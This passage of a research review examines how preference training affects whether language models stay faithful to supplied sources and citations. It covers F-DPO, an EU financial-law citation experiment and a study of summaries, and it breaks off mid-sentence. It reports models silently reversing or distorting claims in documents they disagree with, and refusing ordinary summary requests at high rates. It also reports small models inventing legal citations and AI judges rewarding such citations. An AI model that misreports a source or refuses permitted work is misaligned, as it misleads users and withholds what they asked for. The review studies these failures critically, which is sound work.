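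The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar questions. On AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions, most models already hallucinated rarely. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on six of the seven models, but Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7% initially to 3.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen2.5 14B picked the single correct answer 50.0% of the time initially, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

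GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so the models may partly have learned to produce what it scores as factual. Its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (r = 0.8), but they sometimes reflected something other than factuality. When a model trained with ordinary DPO agreed to help break encryption, GPT-4o-mini gave the response 1 out of 10 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts. The F-DPO model's refusal scored 9. Some of the measured gain in factuality may therefore be a gain in rule compliance.

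### Fluency up, logic down

Zhang and Dong (2025) found a different pattern with another set of pairs. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen1.5 7B with ordinary DPO on Anthropic's public data about helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek-R1 compared the trained models with the originals on about 1,000 answers. The *net win rate* is the share of comparisons the trained model won minus the share it lost.

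Ordinary DPO raised scores for grammar and fluency by 0.62 and lowered scores for coherence and logic by 0.12. The fall in logic is unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval −0.18 to −0.06) and appeared in both models. Factuality hardly changed overall (+0.03), falling slightly for Llama and rising for Qwen. Ordinary DPO can therefore improve style while weakening reasoning, without making answers less factual, and results for one quality are a poor guide to another.

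Zhang and Dong also tried training only a third of the model's layers at a time. They expected the early layers to control grammar and the late ones to control reasoning and factuality. Training the last third beat ordinary DPO on fluency (+0.63), logic (+0.10) and factuality (+0.07). But training any third improved fluency by at least 0.52, which doesn't fit the expected split between early and late layers. Changing fewer layers may just do less damage. These gains were measured against the DPO model, whose logic had already declined, so it is unclear whether the new method beat the original models on logic.

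### What would repair a grounded pair

Factuality labels would not reliably fix the original railway pair. If the company does pay within five working days, both answers are factual, so Δh is 0. F-DPO then does not change the preference order, and training still favours the unsupported clause.

The label would have to record whether the context supports every claim. The smoother answer would then get h = 1 and the stiff one h = 0, so the pair would flip and the same loss would push towards the supported answer. Chaduvula and colleagues did not test labels of this kind. (Pairs built from conflicts between the context and the model's memory come up in "Training that rewards following the supplied context".)

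Even a correct flip discourages the smoother answer's friendly tone and numbered steps, because it rejects the whole answer. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem with factuality by learning only from the correct sentences in the chosen answer and not penalising correct sentences in the rejected one.

Better pairs would avoid much of the problem. The chosen answer could be the smoother one without the five-day clause, and the rejected answer could be the same text with it. The two would be almost identical in style, so the main difference for the model to learn would be support. The artificial errors in the F-DPO data work roughly this way, changing the facts in an answer while keeping it fluent.

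## How judges rewarded invented citations in answers on EU financial rules

In a September 2026 experiment, Rakhmasari and colleagues also put artificial errors into rejected answers when they trained a small model to answer questions about EU financial law. Of the trained models, the one the judges liked best had the worst citations, and it was trained with supervised fine-tuning, not preference optimization.

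### From regulators' answers to preference pairs

The data set, FinRegQA-EU, has 2,138 questions that banks, individuals and others sent to the European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority, along with the official answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Apertus 70B each answered every question. The prompt required them to cite a specific provision for every substantive claim, or to write "no specific provision identified" if they could not.

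Three AI judges (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GLM-4.7-Flash) compared each answer with the official one. They scored it from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness, topic coherence and citation quality. The overall score is the average of the four. All three judges preferred the same answer for 858 questions. Rakhmasari and colleagues kept the 359 of these where at least one judge's overall scores for the two answers differed by 1.5 points or more. Llama wrote the preferred answer in 286 of the 359 pairs.

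They then damaged the rejected answers in one or more of four ways. A *law swap* changes the law cited but keeps the article number, and an *article swap* changes the article number but keeps the law. A *hallucinated citation* adds a reference to a law that does not exist. *Hallucinated text* adds an invented rule without a citation.

Rakhmasari and colleagues trained separate copies of the student model, Llama 3.2 3B, with SFT, DPO, Dr. DPO (a variant meant to cope better with noisy pairs) and GRPO (here, the group robust method by Ramesh and colleagues). The test used 100 other questions.

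| Model | Judge score | Win rate | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.959 | – | 0.245 | – | – |
| SFT | 2.281 | 68% | 0.181 | 5.11 | 300 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 49% | 0.229 | 1.59 | 237 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 50% | 0.223 | 1.93 | 223 |
| GRPO (group robust) | 2.056 | 49% | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200 |

The win rate is the share of questions on which the judges scored the trained model's answer above the untuned model's. Citation F1 compares the cited provisions with those in the official answer.

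One test question was whether Article 97(1)(b) of the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, applies to pay-by-invoice purchases when a credit line covers the payer's funds. The article requires strong customer authentication, such as a password plus a code. The official answer is that the article applies with or without a credit line. The GRPO model answered "Yes" and restated the question as a sentence, with one citation. The SFT model wrote 415 words with seven citations. It stated that the article applies where a credit line does *not* cover the funds, argued that the article leaves the credit-line case open, and concluded tentatively that authentication "should be applied". The judges gave the SFT answer the higher score for citation quality.

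### What the judges rewarded

SFT scored higher than the untuned model by 0.53 points on topic coherence, 0.42 on citation quality, 0.31 on completeness and only 0.02 on accuracy. Citation quality accounts for a third of SFT's total gain and about 44% of its lead over DPO, so Rakhmasari and colleagues overstate its role when they attribute SFT's advantage almost entirely to it. SFT would still rank first if citation quality were excluded from the overall score.

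The judges rated the SFT model's citations poorly too, at an average of 2.17 out of 5. The scoring guide reserves 2 for citations that are mostly generic or include several errors. Their mistake was to rate these citations above DPO's, which scored 1.83.

The scoring guide may have encouraged this. It gives the lowest score, 1, both to answers with no citations and to answers with fabricated ones. An answer with fabricated citations therefore scores no worse than one with none, and it scores higher whenever a judge fails to spot the fabrication. The judges could compare an answer's citations with those in the official answer, but they had no copy of the laws to check any others.

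The judges may also have preferred the SFT answers because they were looking for the official references and found slightly more of them there. Citation F1 is twice the number of matching provisions divided by the combined length of the model's and the official citation lists. If a typical official answer cites three provisions, the SFT model's F1 of 0.181 with 5.11 citations implies about 0.73 correct provisions per answer, while DPO's figures imply about 0.53. This rough calculation treats the averages as if they described one typical answer and assumes that no answer cites a provision twice. It also suggests that the SFT model cited about four times as many wrong provisions as DPO, but the scoring guide does not specify how much to deduct for each one.

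There is better evidence that citations alone can sway a judge. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) added source labels and similar material to answers without changing their substance, then asked judges to choose between the two versions or call a tie. On 200 pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length alone did not explain the effect, which was strongest for versions with source labels. These were not the judges in the FinRegQA-EU experiment, and they had no official answer to compare with. But the result makes it more plausible that the SFT model's citations helped its score, apart from any effect of its longer answers.

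Telling judges to ignore citations reduced the effect but also made them miss real differences in quality. The same study included pairs where the answer without citations had the more complete reasoning, and human annotators preferred that answer in 91 of 100 cases. Under the strictest instructions, the judges called most of these pairs ties, and GPT-5.5 picked the better answer only 2% of the time. In a two-step method, the judge first rewrote each answer without its citation formatting, keeping a record of its support, and then compared the results. With this method, the three commercial judges picked the better answer in at least 97% of cases, but it cost five to six times as much.

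In FinRegQA-EU, the judges did not share a standard for citation quality. On the two large models' answers, agreement between Qwen and GLM was α = 0.014 for citation quality but 0.68 for accuracy. The other two pairs of judges reached 0.35 and 0.41 for citation quality. Weighted κ for Qwen and GLM was higher, at 0.24. Unlike α, κ allows for one judge being generally stricter when it estimates chance agreement, so part of the disagreement may be a difference in strictness. Averaging the scores hides this disagreement, and all three judges could still favour long lists of references. People may not share that bias. In the SciArena votes that Hou and colleagues analysed, researchers penalised extra citations.

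### Why supervised fine-tuning lost the most

SFT trains a model to imitate complete answers, including their length and the number of provisions they cite. The training answers came from models more than 20 times larger, which were prompted to give a citation for every claim. A 3B model can easily learn to cite that often, but it is much harder for it to learn which provision to cite for which claim from a few hundred examples.

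DPO learns from the difference between a preferred answer and a rejected one. Swapping the law in a citation leaves the number of citations unchanged, so it doesn't train the model to cite more. Adding a hallucinated citation makes the rejected answer's list longer, which should train the model to cite less. Both could explain why the DPO model averaged 1.59 citations instead of 5.11.

Lin and colleagues found the opposite with biographies, where DPO did much more damage than SFT. In their pairs, only the chosen answers had details that the model had not learned, so DPO trained it to prefer such details. In FinRegQA-EU, other models generated both answers, and the rejected one had errors added to it. The difference between the chosen and rejected answers seems to matter more than the choice between SFT and DPO.

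The experiment cannot show whether the judges' choices caused the SFT model's excess citations. The judges might have favoured answers with many citations, which SFT then copied, or both large models might have cited heavily regardless of which answer won. Training a copy on the rejected answers, as they were before any damage, would help separate these explanations, and training one on the official answers would show whether better examples fix the problem. Rakhmasari and colleagues also used the judges' overall score to choose which saved version of each model to test, so any bias towards citations could have affected that choice too.

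The chosen answers also had errors. The judges gave Llama 3.3's answers an average of only 2.3 to 2.4 out of 5 for accuracy, although the chosen ones were probably better than average.

A worked example from Rakhmasari and colleagues suggests how bad the citations could be. The question is whether payment companies may convert thresholds in euros to round amounts in other currencies. The chosen answer, described as the regulator's, relies on Article 28(3) of Regulation 2022/2554. But the answer the European Banking Authority published cites Articles 11, 16 and 18 of a different regulation, 2018/389. Article 28(3) requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, as another of the authority's answers explains. The prompt for the large models uses the same citation to show the correct format, so one of them probably copied it.

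In that example, the law swap replaces one wrong law with another. A model trained on the pair with DPO would learn nothing about the right law, and one trained with SFT would learn to cite a wrong one. A single example cannot show how common this was.

### Citing from memory

None of the models received the text of the laws. The prompt contained the question, the name of the relevant law, the topic and some background from the person who asked, and Rakhmasari and colleagues describe no search or retrieval step. The experiment therefore tests attribution from memory, not grounding faithfulness. A model that invents provisions from memory might cite correctly if given the text.

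Citing law from memory is very hard. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) asked 21 models to name the cases that a US court had cited in a given dispute. No model reached a citation F1 of 7 out of 100, and Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.75. The untuned copy of that model scored 24.5 on the same scale on the EU questions.

Case citations are probably harder to remember because they include volume and page numbers, but the EU questions also often include part of the answer. The pay-by-invoice question names Article 97(1)(b) of PSD2, and the European Banking Authority's official answer cites that article, Article 4 and an annex. The GRPO model repeated only the article named in the question. If the annex doesn't count, that gives it perfect precision, a recall of one half and a citation F1 of 0.67. In the question about euro thresholds, the background names all three articles the official answer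 cites.

Citation F1 in this experiment may therefore partly measure how closely a model keeps to the provisions in its prompt. Brief answers that repeat those provisions would score well, and the SFT model would lose points by adding others. A program that copies every provision from the prompt would be a useful baseline. If it scored above 0.245, we could learn little about the trained models' legal knowledge from their scores.

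### What one reference list can establish

Rakhmasari and colleagues call the SFT model's extra citations largely hallucinated. Citation F1 cannot establish this, because a provision missing from the official answer may still exist and be relevant. Reviewers of unmatched citations in LegalCiteBench sorted them into cases that did not exist, garbled references to real cases, real cases that did not help, and real cases that might help. The same check on a sample of SFT answers would show how many citations were invented.

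Checking citations against an incomplete list can make real ones look invented. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, checked four commercial models' citations of Ukrainian law against a database of provisions that courts had cited. With an early version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations appeared to be invented, but this fell to 0.1% to 1.1% when the same answers were checked against a much larger version. The early version had also rejected 54 citations by a fifth system, all of which were to real provisions.

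A regulator's answer cites far fewer provisions than either database contains, but they are relevant to the question. Ovcharov argues that citing real provisions for the wrong point is the more important problem, and checking only whether a provision exists would miss it. A 3B model may also invent provisions far more often than the commercial models did. The SFT model's low score is good evidence that it strayed from the official references, but weaker evidence that it invented citations.

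### Small differences and the law-swap result

Rakhmasari and colleagues also trained four DPO models, each on only one kind of damage. The examples come from the question about euro thresholds.

| Damage to the rejected answer | Example | Judge score | Win rate | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law swap | Article 28(3) of a directive on investment fund managers | 2.027 | 43% | 0.251 |
| Article swap | Article 126(3) instead of Article 28(3) | 1.989 | 44% | 0.231 |
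| Hallucinated citation | "Regulation (EU) No 9138/2039, Article 731" | 1.999 | 45% | 0.230 |
| Hallucinated text | An exemption for branches with fewer than 50 employees | 2.001 | 44% | 0.225 |

Of the trained models, only the law-swap model has a higher citation F1 than the untuned one, and the gain is just 0.006. Over 100 questions that adds up to 0.6, less than the effect of one answer going from no correct citations to a perfect list. By the same calculation, ordinary DPO lost the equivalent of 1.6 perfect answers and SFT lost 6.4. Only the SFT loss looks large enough to take seriously, and even that has no confidence interval. The judges' preference for SFT is better supported, since a 68% win rate on 100 questions has a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 76%.

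Apart from SFT's, the reported gains in judge score also do not match the stated baseline of 1.959 and instead imply one of about 1.97. For example, DPO's score of 2.085 would be a gain of 0.126, but Rakhmasari and colleagues report 0.113. Perhaps they generated or scored the untuned model's answers again for later comparisons. A shift of 0.01 hardly affects SFT's gain of 0.322, but it matters for the article-swap model, whose reported gain is only 0.016.

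If the law-swap advantage is real, it need not mean that the model learned more law. Ovcharov used DPO to train a 3B model on similar swaps and on invented article numbers, and the model distinguished correct text from damaged text 99.7% of the time. He warns that it could do this from surface clues, such as article numbers above 9000. A regulation dated 2039 is just as easy to spot. In a law swap, the prompt often names the correct law, so the model could improve its citations by learning to cite that law, without gaining any legal knowledge.

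## Source reports that change when the model disagrees

Most of the unfaithful answers so far added something, such as an invented payment time or a string of wrong citations. An answer can also be unfaithful by suppressing or reversing something the source states. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when they "disagree" with a document, meaning that it makes a claim that conflicts with what they learned in training. The main task was to summarise a document in one sentence without citations, so adding references did not cause this failure.

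### One document with two claims

Zahraei and colleagues built 940 pairs of documents. Each document averages 264 words and presents a claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in a pair are identical except for the claim. In one harmless pair, the *confirming* document reports that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the *opposing* document reports that the Sun orbits the Earth. A faithful summary of the opposing document would state that a large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth, even though that is false.

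The pairs fall into three groups:

- 386 pairs concern safety. Their opposing claims are health or science misinformation, or stereotypes about social groups.
- 248 pairs concern facts and mathematics, where a false claim carries no particular danger.
- 306 pairs concern contested questions in politics, history and science, on which a model should have no firm answer of its own.

The main measure is the *FaithGap*:

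FaithGap = F(confirming) − F(opposing)

where F is the percentage of summaries that an AI judge labels faithful. After DPO, for example, the open model Tulu-3 70B summarised 96.7% of the confirming documents faithfully but only 65.5% of the opposing ones, so its FaithGap was 31.2 points. Awkward wording or a difficult layout cannot explain the gap, because the two documents share both.

The judge gave each summary one of eight labels. The examples here are invented.

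| Label | Summary of the document about the Sun |
|---|---|
| Faithful | "A large study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Transparent disclaimer | The same sentence, followed by "[Note: this contradicts established astronomy.]" |
| Hedging | "A study claims that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Editorial labelling | "A study falsely concluded that the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Appended correction | "A study confirmed that the Sun orbits the Earth. However, the Earth orbits the Sun." |
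| Reframing | "A satirical text imagines a study in which the Sun orbits the Earth." |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." |
| Silent reversal | "A large study confirmed that the Earth orbits the Sun." |

Only the first two count as faithful. *Silent reversal* is the most serious failure, because readers believe the opposite of what the document reports and have no reason to check.

Some of the other labels are debatable. The judge's instructions treat "according to the document" as hedging, although the AIS test for human raters uses almost exactly that phrase to define attribution. A refusal counts as a failure here, but not under the definition of faithfulness used so far. An appended correction also shows the reader the disagreement, much as a disclaimer does.

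Models with similar FaithGaps can therefore behave very differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 32.3 points, close to Tulu-3 70B's 31.2. On the opposing safety documents, Claude refused in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%, while Tulu-3 silently reversed it in 46.9%.

The judge, Qwen2.5 32B, seems reliable. Five people labelled 100 outputs, and their agreement (κ) was 0.952 on whether an output was faithful and 0.869 on the eight labels. The judge matched the majority on faithfulness for all 100 outputs and on the eight labels for 99. It did far better than most of the judges in earlier sections, probably because it had to check only a single claim, which it was given in advance. All 100 outputs came from one model, though, so the judge could be less accurate on outputs from other models.

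### The gap before and after DPO

All 22 models that Zahraei and colleagues tested had a positive FaithGap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Comparing finished models can't show which stage of training produced the gap. But the developers of Tulu-3 and OLMo-3 publish versions from before DPO, after DPO, and after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check.

| Model | Stage | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | FaithGap |
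|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | SFT | 95.9% | 89.6% | 6.3 |
| | DPO | 96.2% | 70.1% | 26.1 |
| | Final | 96.4% | 73.2% | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | SFT | 97.1% | 92.9% | 4.2 |
| | DPO | 96.7% | 65.5% | 31.2 |
| | Final | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | SFT | 99.3% | 94.3% | 5.0 |
| | DPO | 98.1% | 86.8% | 11.3 |
| | Final | 98.4% | 86.8% | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | SFT | 98.9% | 86.6% | 12.3 |
| | DPO | 96.6% | 71.9% | 24.7 |
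| | Final | 96.9% | 75.9% | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in every model, and the final stage did little to reduce it. Faithfulness to the confirming documents hardly changed, so the models had not become worse at summarising in general.

The change was largest on safety documents. Before DPO, Tulu-3 70B summarised 90.9% of the 386 opposing ones faithfully and silently reversed 6.2% (about 24). After DPO, it summarised 36.3% faithfully and reversed 46.9% (181).

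In Zahraei and colleagues' figures for these documents, hedging rose slightly after DPO, from 2.3% to 4.9%, and visible changes of all kinds rose from about 3% to 17%. These figures don't support their argument that DPO trained away the hedges and disclaimers that would have made the changes visible. DPO made the model alter far more summaries, but most of the altered ones were silent reversals both before and after.

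Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap, for example, was 7.2 points at 8B and 26.1 at 70B. But size alone does not produce the gap, because before DPO the larger Tulu-3 model had a smaller gap than the 8B one.

The effect of DPO also depends on the task. Zahraei and colleagues gave the models the same documents with three other requests: answer a question about the study's conclusion, say whether the document supports the claim, or extract the conclusion in the document's own words. The table shows the FaithGap before and after DPO.

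| Model | Summary | Question | Support label | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 → 26.1 | 26.3 → 23.2 | 28.2 → 31.4 | 1.2 → 12.1 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 → 31.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.0 → 2.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 → 11.3 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 6.7 → 3.8 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 → 24.7 | 3.8 → 14.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

On question answering, the task closest to what a retrieval assistant does, the gap grew in three of the four models. Tulu-3 8B already had a gap of 26.3 points after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and DPO slightly reduced it. A developer would blame SFT for that model's gap after testing it only on questions, but DPO after testing it only on summaries.

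Less official documents produced milder changes. When seven models summarised 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, the judge marked 37% to 46% of the summaries as unfaithful. But only 2 of 4,592 responses, including those written after step-by-step reasoning, silently reversed what the post said. Most of the failures in the direct summaries were hedges. A hedge such as "the author claims" is arguably a fair description of an anonymous post with no evidence, so the true rate of distortion may be lower. FaithGap cannot be calculated for these posts because they have no confirming versions.

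### Training with and without safety data

If models alter these summaries because developers train them to avoid harm, removing that training should reduce the alterations. Zahraei and colleagues tested this by training Llama 3.1 8B on the Tulu-3 data, once in full and once without the examples in which the assistant refuses, warns or otherwise tries to prevent harm. An AI classifier identified those examples. The researchers repeated some of the remaining examples so that both models received the same amount of training.

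| Training | Safety | Facts and mathematics | Contested questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, full data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| SFT and DPO, full data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| SFT and DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

After DPO, the overall FaithGap was 21.8 points with the safety data and 20.2 without it. The difference is small because removing the safety data reduced the gap by 7.5 points on safety documents but increased it by 4.2 on facts and mathematics. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the model relied more on its own knowledge without the safety training. The repeated examples might also have contributed, if many of them rewarded answering from memory.

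Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety documents, which seems too strong. By their own figures, the safety data accounts for less than a fifth of the 40.4-point gap on these documents. Without that data, DPO still more than doubled the gap, from 14.9 to 32.9 points. The classifier used to remove safety data may have missed some examples, but it clearly removed many, because the DPO model's score on safety tests fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

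The experiment also shows that DPO is not the only source. The gap after SFT was already more than 40% of the gap after DPO, with or without safety data. (The figure for SFT may include some gap from pretraining, since none of the models tested was a purely pretrained one.)

### Why preference pairs might reward a changed summary

Zahraei and colleagues propose that faithful summaries of opposing sources were marked as rejected in the DPO pairs, because the labels favoured "harmless and helpful" answers. The model would then learn that repeating an objectionable claim is penalized more than changing it.

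The developers made the pairs somewhat differently. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), GPT-4o rated most of the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

Truthfulness ratings could have had a similar effect, though. Tulu-3's method builds on the earlier UltraFeedback, and *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes a truthfulness prompt in that style. The prompt lists contradicting established knowledge and contradicting the input as two kinds of hallucination. A faithful summary of the document about the Sun contradicts established knowledge, and a summary that silently reverses the document's claim contradicts the input.

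As an invented example, suppose both summaries get 4 for helpfulness and 4 for honesty. The faithful one gets 5 for instruction following but 2 for truthfulness, an average of 3.75. The reversed one gets 4 for instruction following and 5 for truthfulness, an average of 4.25, so it becomes the chosen answer even if nobody considered harm. Zahraei and colleagues do not report how many such pairs the training data contains.

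OLMo-3 fits their explanation even less well. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs that needed no judge, because the chosen answer came from a large model (Qwen3 32B) and the rejected one from a very small model (Qwen3 0.6B). Such pairs could still teach a model to change what its sources say if the large model did so more often than the small one, but not because anyone had labelled faithful summaries as harmful. A GPT model did judge other OLMo-3 pairs.

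Zahraei and colleagues also tested the preference signal more directly by scoring responses with Tulu-3's published reward model. They wrote a faithful and an unfaithful response for each of the 940 items in two formats, using fixed templates to keep length, tone and fluency the same. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so the scores are only an indirect measure of what the preference labels favoured.

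The reward model preferred the faithful response in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions but only 78.6% on safety content, so the labels did not simply reward changing the source. Dividing the pairs more finely makes the explanation harder to defend. The next table combines some of Zahraei and colleagues' categories.

| Type of claim | Reward model prefers the faithful response | Tulu-3 70B's faithful summaries of opposing documents after DPO |
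|---|---|---|
| General facts | 23% | 56% |
| Health and science misinformation | 59% | 46% |
| Stereotypes | 86% | 33% |
| Mathematics | 93% | 81% |
| Contested questions | 97% | 94% |

Tulu-3 70B was least faithful on stereotypes, although the reward model usually scored faithful responses higher on these. General facts, which carry no safety risk, were the only category where it usually scored unfaithful responses higher. This pattern looks more like a bias toward true statements than toward harmless ones.

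The result also changed when Zahraei and colleagues used real summaries instead of templates. On safety documents, the reward model gave unfaithful summaries a slightly higher average score, though the difference could be due to chance. For summaries that OLMo-3 7B wrote during DPO training, the reward model favoured the unfaithful ones at all eight points tested, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Zahraei and colleagues point out that the real unfaithful summaries were often fluent, well-structured corrections, while the templated ones were cruder.

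The study's closest evidence of a trade-off between faithfulness and fluency is that the reward model usually preferred the faithful response when both were equally well written, but this preference disappeared or reversed when the unfaithful response could be better written. The study did not compare DPO with other training methods on the same data, so it cannot show whether a model trained on these labels with another method would have learned the same thing.

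### False data about less familiar subjects

Kochelka and colleagues studied a similar conflict in September 2026 by having nine open models turn short database entries about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. Some entries were true, some contained false details about real subjects, and some were fictional.

Their more reliable judge scored sentences from false entries 0.05 points lower on average, but an average can hide rare, serious errors. If all the other sentences were equally good, this penalty would correspond to about 1.2% of the sentences from false entries falling from a perfect 5 to a 1. That is far below Tulu-3 70B's FaithGap of 21 points on facts and mathematics after DPO.

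A likely reason is that the models had no firm knowledge of these subjects. Even the two largest models correctly sorted the entries into true, false and fictional only a little over half the time, while random guessing would get a third right. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found FaithGaps close to zero on contested questions. A model is probably most likely to change a claim when it has learned a different answer well.

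That cannot be the whole explanation, because the large models scored almost as well on entries they had classified as false (4.92) as on those they had classified as true (4.94). The tasks differed too, since turning a database entry into a sentence leaves less room for reinterpretation than summarising a study. Kochelka and colleagues also tested mostly newer models and did not compare them before and after preference tuning, so their results do not contradict the increase during DPO.

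Individual cases still show the same failure. When the data gave 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the historically correct 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of a Karel Kryl album because the singer had not yet been born.

Kochelka and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with small FaithGaps. Their main judge scored true entries 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, but false entries only 0.16 points higher. This difference in leniency is larger than the effect they wanted to measure. A similar bias could produce a gap of a few points in the summary experiment but could hardly explain the increase from 4.2 to 31.2, because the same judge scored both versions of the model on the same documents.

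### Prompts and rebuilt preference pairs

The easiest remedy to try is instructing the model to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of its own. When Zahraei and colleagues gave 15 models this instruction, the median gain in faithfulness to opposing documents was 8.8 points. GPT-4o improved from 78.6% to 96.1% and Llama 3.1 70B from 69.6% to 86.8%.

Other models got worse, including Gemma 3 12B, which fell from 86.7% to 80.1%, and the final version of Tulu-3 8B, which fell from 73.2% to 68.0%. (Zahraei and colleagues count five models that got worse, but one of the five scores did not change.) Gemma had often repeated a stereotype from the document and then added a separate disclaimer, and such answers counted as faithful. The instruction banned disclaimers as well as corrections. Gemma stopped adding disclaimers, and its faithfulness on those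 documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.

Even GPT-4o reversed some claims. Given a document stating that nuclear radiation causes immediate death at any dose, it wrote that an international study had found evidence refuting this. Kochelka and colleagues also found that telling the models to treat the data as authoritative made almost no difference, although the models had little room to improve.

Asking the model to reason before summarising did not reliably help either. It increased the FaithGap from 26.1 to 40.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B but reduced it from 31.2 to 26.1 for the DPO-trained Tulu-3 70B. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap stayed at about 32 points and so did not reflect a sharp fall in both faithfulness rates, from 99.0% to 42.4% on confirming documents and from 66.7% to 10.3% on opposing ones. Claude's reasoning often treated documents as misinformation or satire, including some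 that made true claims.

Zahraei and colleagues addressed the training itself by changing the preference pairs. Starting from the SFT version of Tulu-3 8B, they ran DPO on 1,119 pairs in which the chosen answer was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected one was unfaithful. The test prompts had no system message, so the original DPO model has a gap of 21.6 points here instead of 26.1.

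| Version of Tulu-3 8B | Faithful, confirming | Faithful, opposing | FaithGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 94.7% | 88.4% | 6.3 |
| SFT and original DPO | 95.7% | 74.1% | 21.6 |
| SFT and DPO on rebuilt pairs | 97.4% | 86.7% | 10.7 |

Training on the rebuilt pairs left a gap of 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points after the original DPO. This fits the idea that the content of the pairs matters more than the use of DPO. The rebuilt pairs avoided most of the damage but did not improve on the SFT model, which had a gap of only 6.3 points and was slightly more faithful to opposing documents.

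The comparison also changed more than the labels. The original training used about 271,000 pairs, so some of the improvement may come simply from doing much less of the usual preference training. Running DPO on 1,119 ordinary pairs would test this. Zahraei and colleagues did not measure whether the retrained model was still as safe or as capable, so it is unclear what the improvement cost. Mixing the rebuilt pairs into the original data would be a more realistic test. (Another kind of training data, passages that contradict what the model has memorised, comes up in "Training that rewards following the supplied context".)

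Some evidence suggests that the ability to report such claims survives DPO. Zahraei and colleagues took a fixed set of faithful and unfaithful summaries and measured how strongly each version of OLMo-3 7B favoured the faithful ones. On safety documents, this preference weakened at DPO but never reversed. In Gemma 3 27B, they found a pattern of internal activity that separated opposing documents from confirming ones. Adjusting the model's activity along a related pattern raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 test items.

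### When correcting a source is right

Zahraei and colleagues limit their argument to requests for what a source states. Someone who asks for a summary of a document may want to rebut it, check it or record it, and needs to know what it claims. A doctor's notes should record the symptoms a patient described, even if they seem implausible. But someone who asks whether to drink bleach needs a warning, whatever a retrieved page recommends.

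If the user makes the false claim and wants to know what is true, it is better to correct the claim openly. *From Passive Response to Proactive Correction* (2026) evaluates answers to questions that contain false statements. Its scoring guide gives 5 points for identifying the error and answering correctly, but only 2 for answering without mentioning the error. Silent correction is therefore a poor answer even when the goal is to correct the user.

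Models can also accept a source too readily. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a nonsense word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance, then asked nine models whether the treatment worked better than the alternative. The models generally accepted the altered evidence and answered confidently, and one calculated results for the patients treated with a ladder. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the share of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher than for the original trials.

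This result may differ from the silent reversals because a model already has an answer about what the Sun orbits and can substitute it for the report's claim. For the results of a trial of ladders, it has only the numbers in the report. The trial questions also asked for a comparison, which may have drawn attention away from whether the treatment made sense.

An open disclaimer would improve both kinds of answer. The model could report that the trial favoured the ladder and add, separately, that a ladder is not a plausible treatment and the report probably contains an error. The reader would then know what is in the source and why to doubt it. If the railway assistant had learned that the refund fee was €15, it could write that section 7 sets a fee of €10 and note that the fee may have changed. It should not give the fee as €15 and cite section 7.

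Strictly speaking, the context doesn't support such a note, but it makes sense to count the answer as faithful because the note leaves the source's claim intact and doesn't present the model's opinion as part of the source. An automatic checker that compares every statement with the context would still mark the note as unsupported, and training on that score would discourage disclaimers, just as the instruction to Gemma did.

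## Reward models that check the answer against the context

Several of the AI judges in earlier sections could not check an answer properly because they were not shown the cited papers (in Hou and colleagues' tests) or the laws (in the FinRegQA-EU experiment). Showing a judge the context is not enough, because a judge trained on general preferences can have the right passages in its prompt and still favour the longer or more confident answer.

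### Criteria in a fixed order

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, measured this with a benchmark called ContextualJudgeBench. It has 2,000 pairs of answers, each with a context, and one answer in each pair is better by the first of these criteria on which the two differ:

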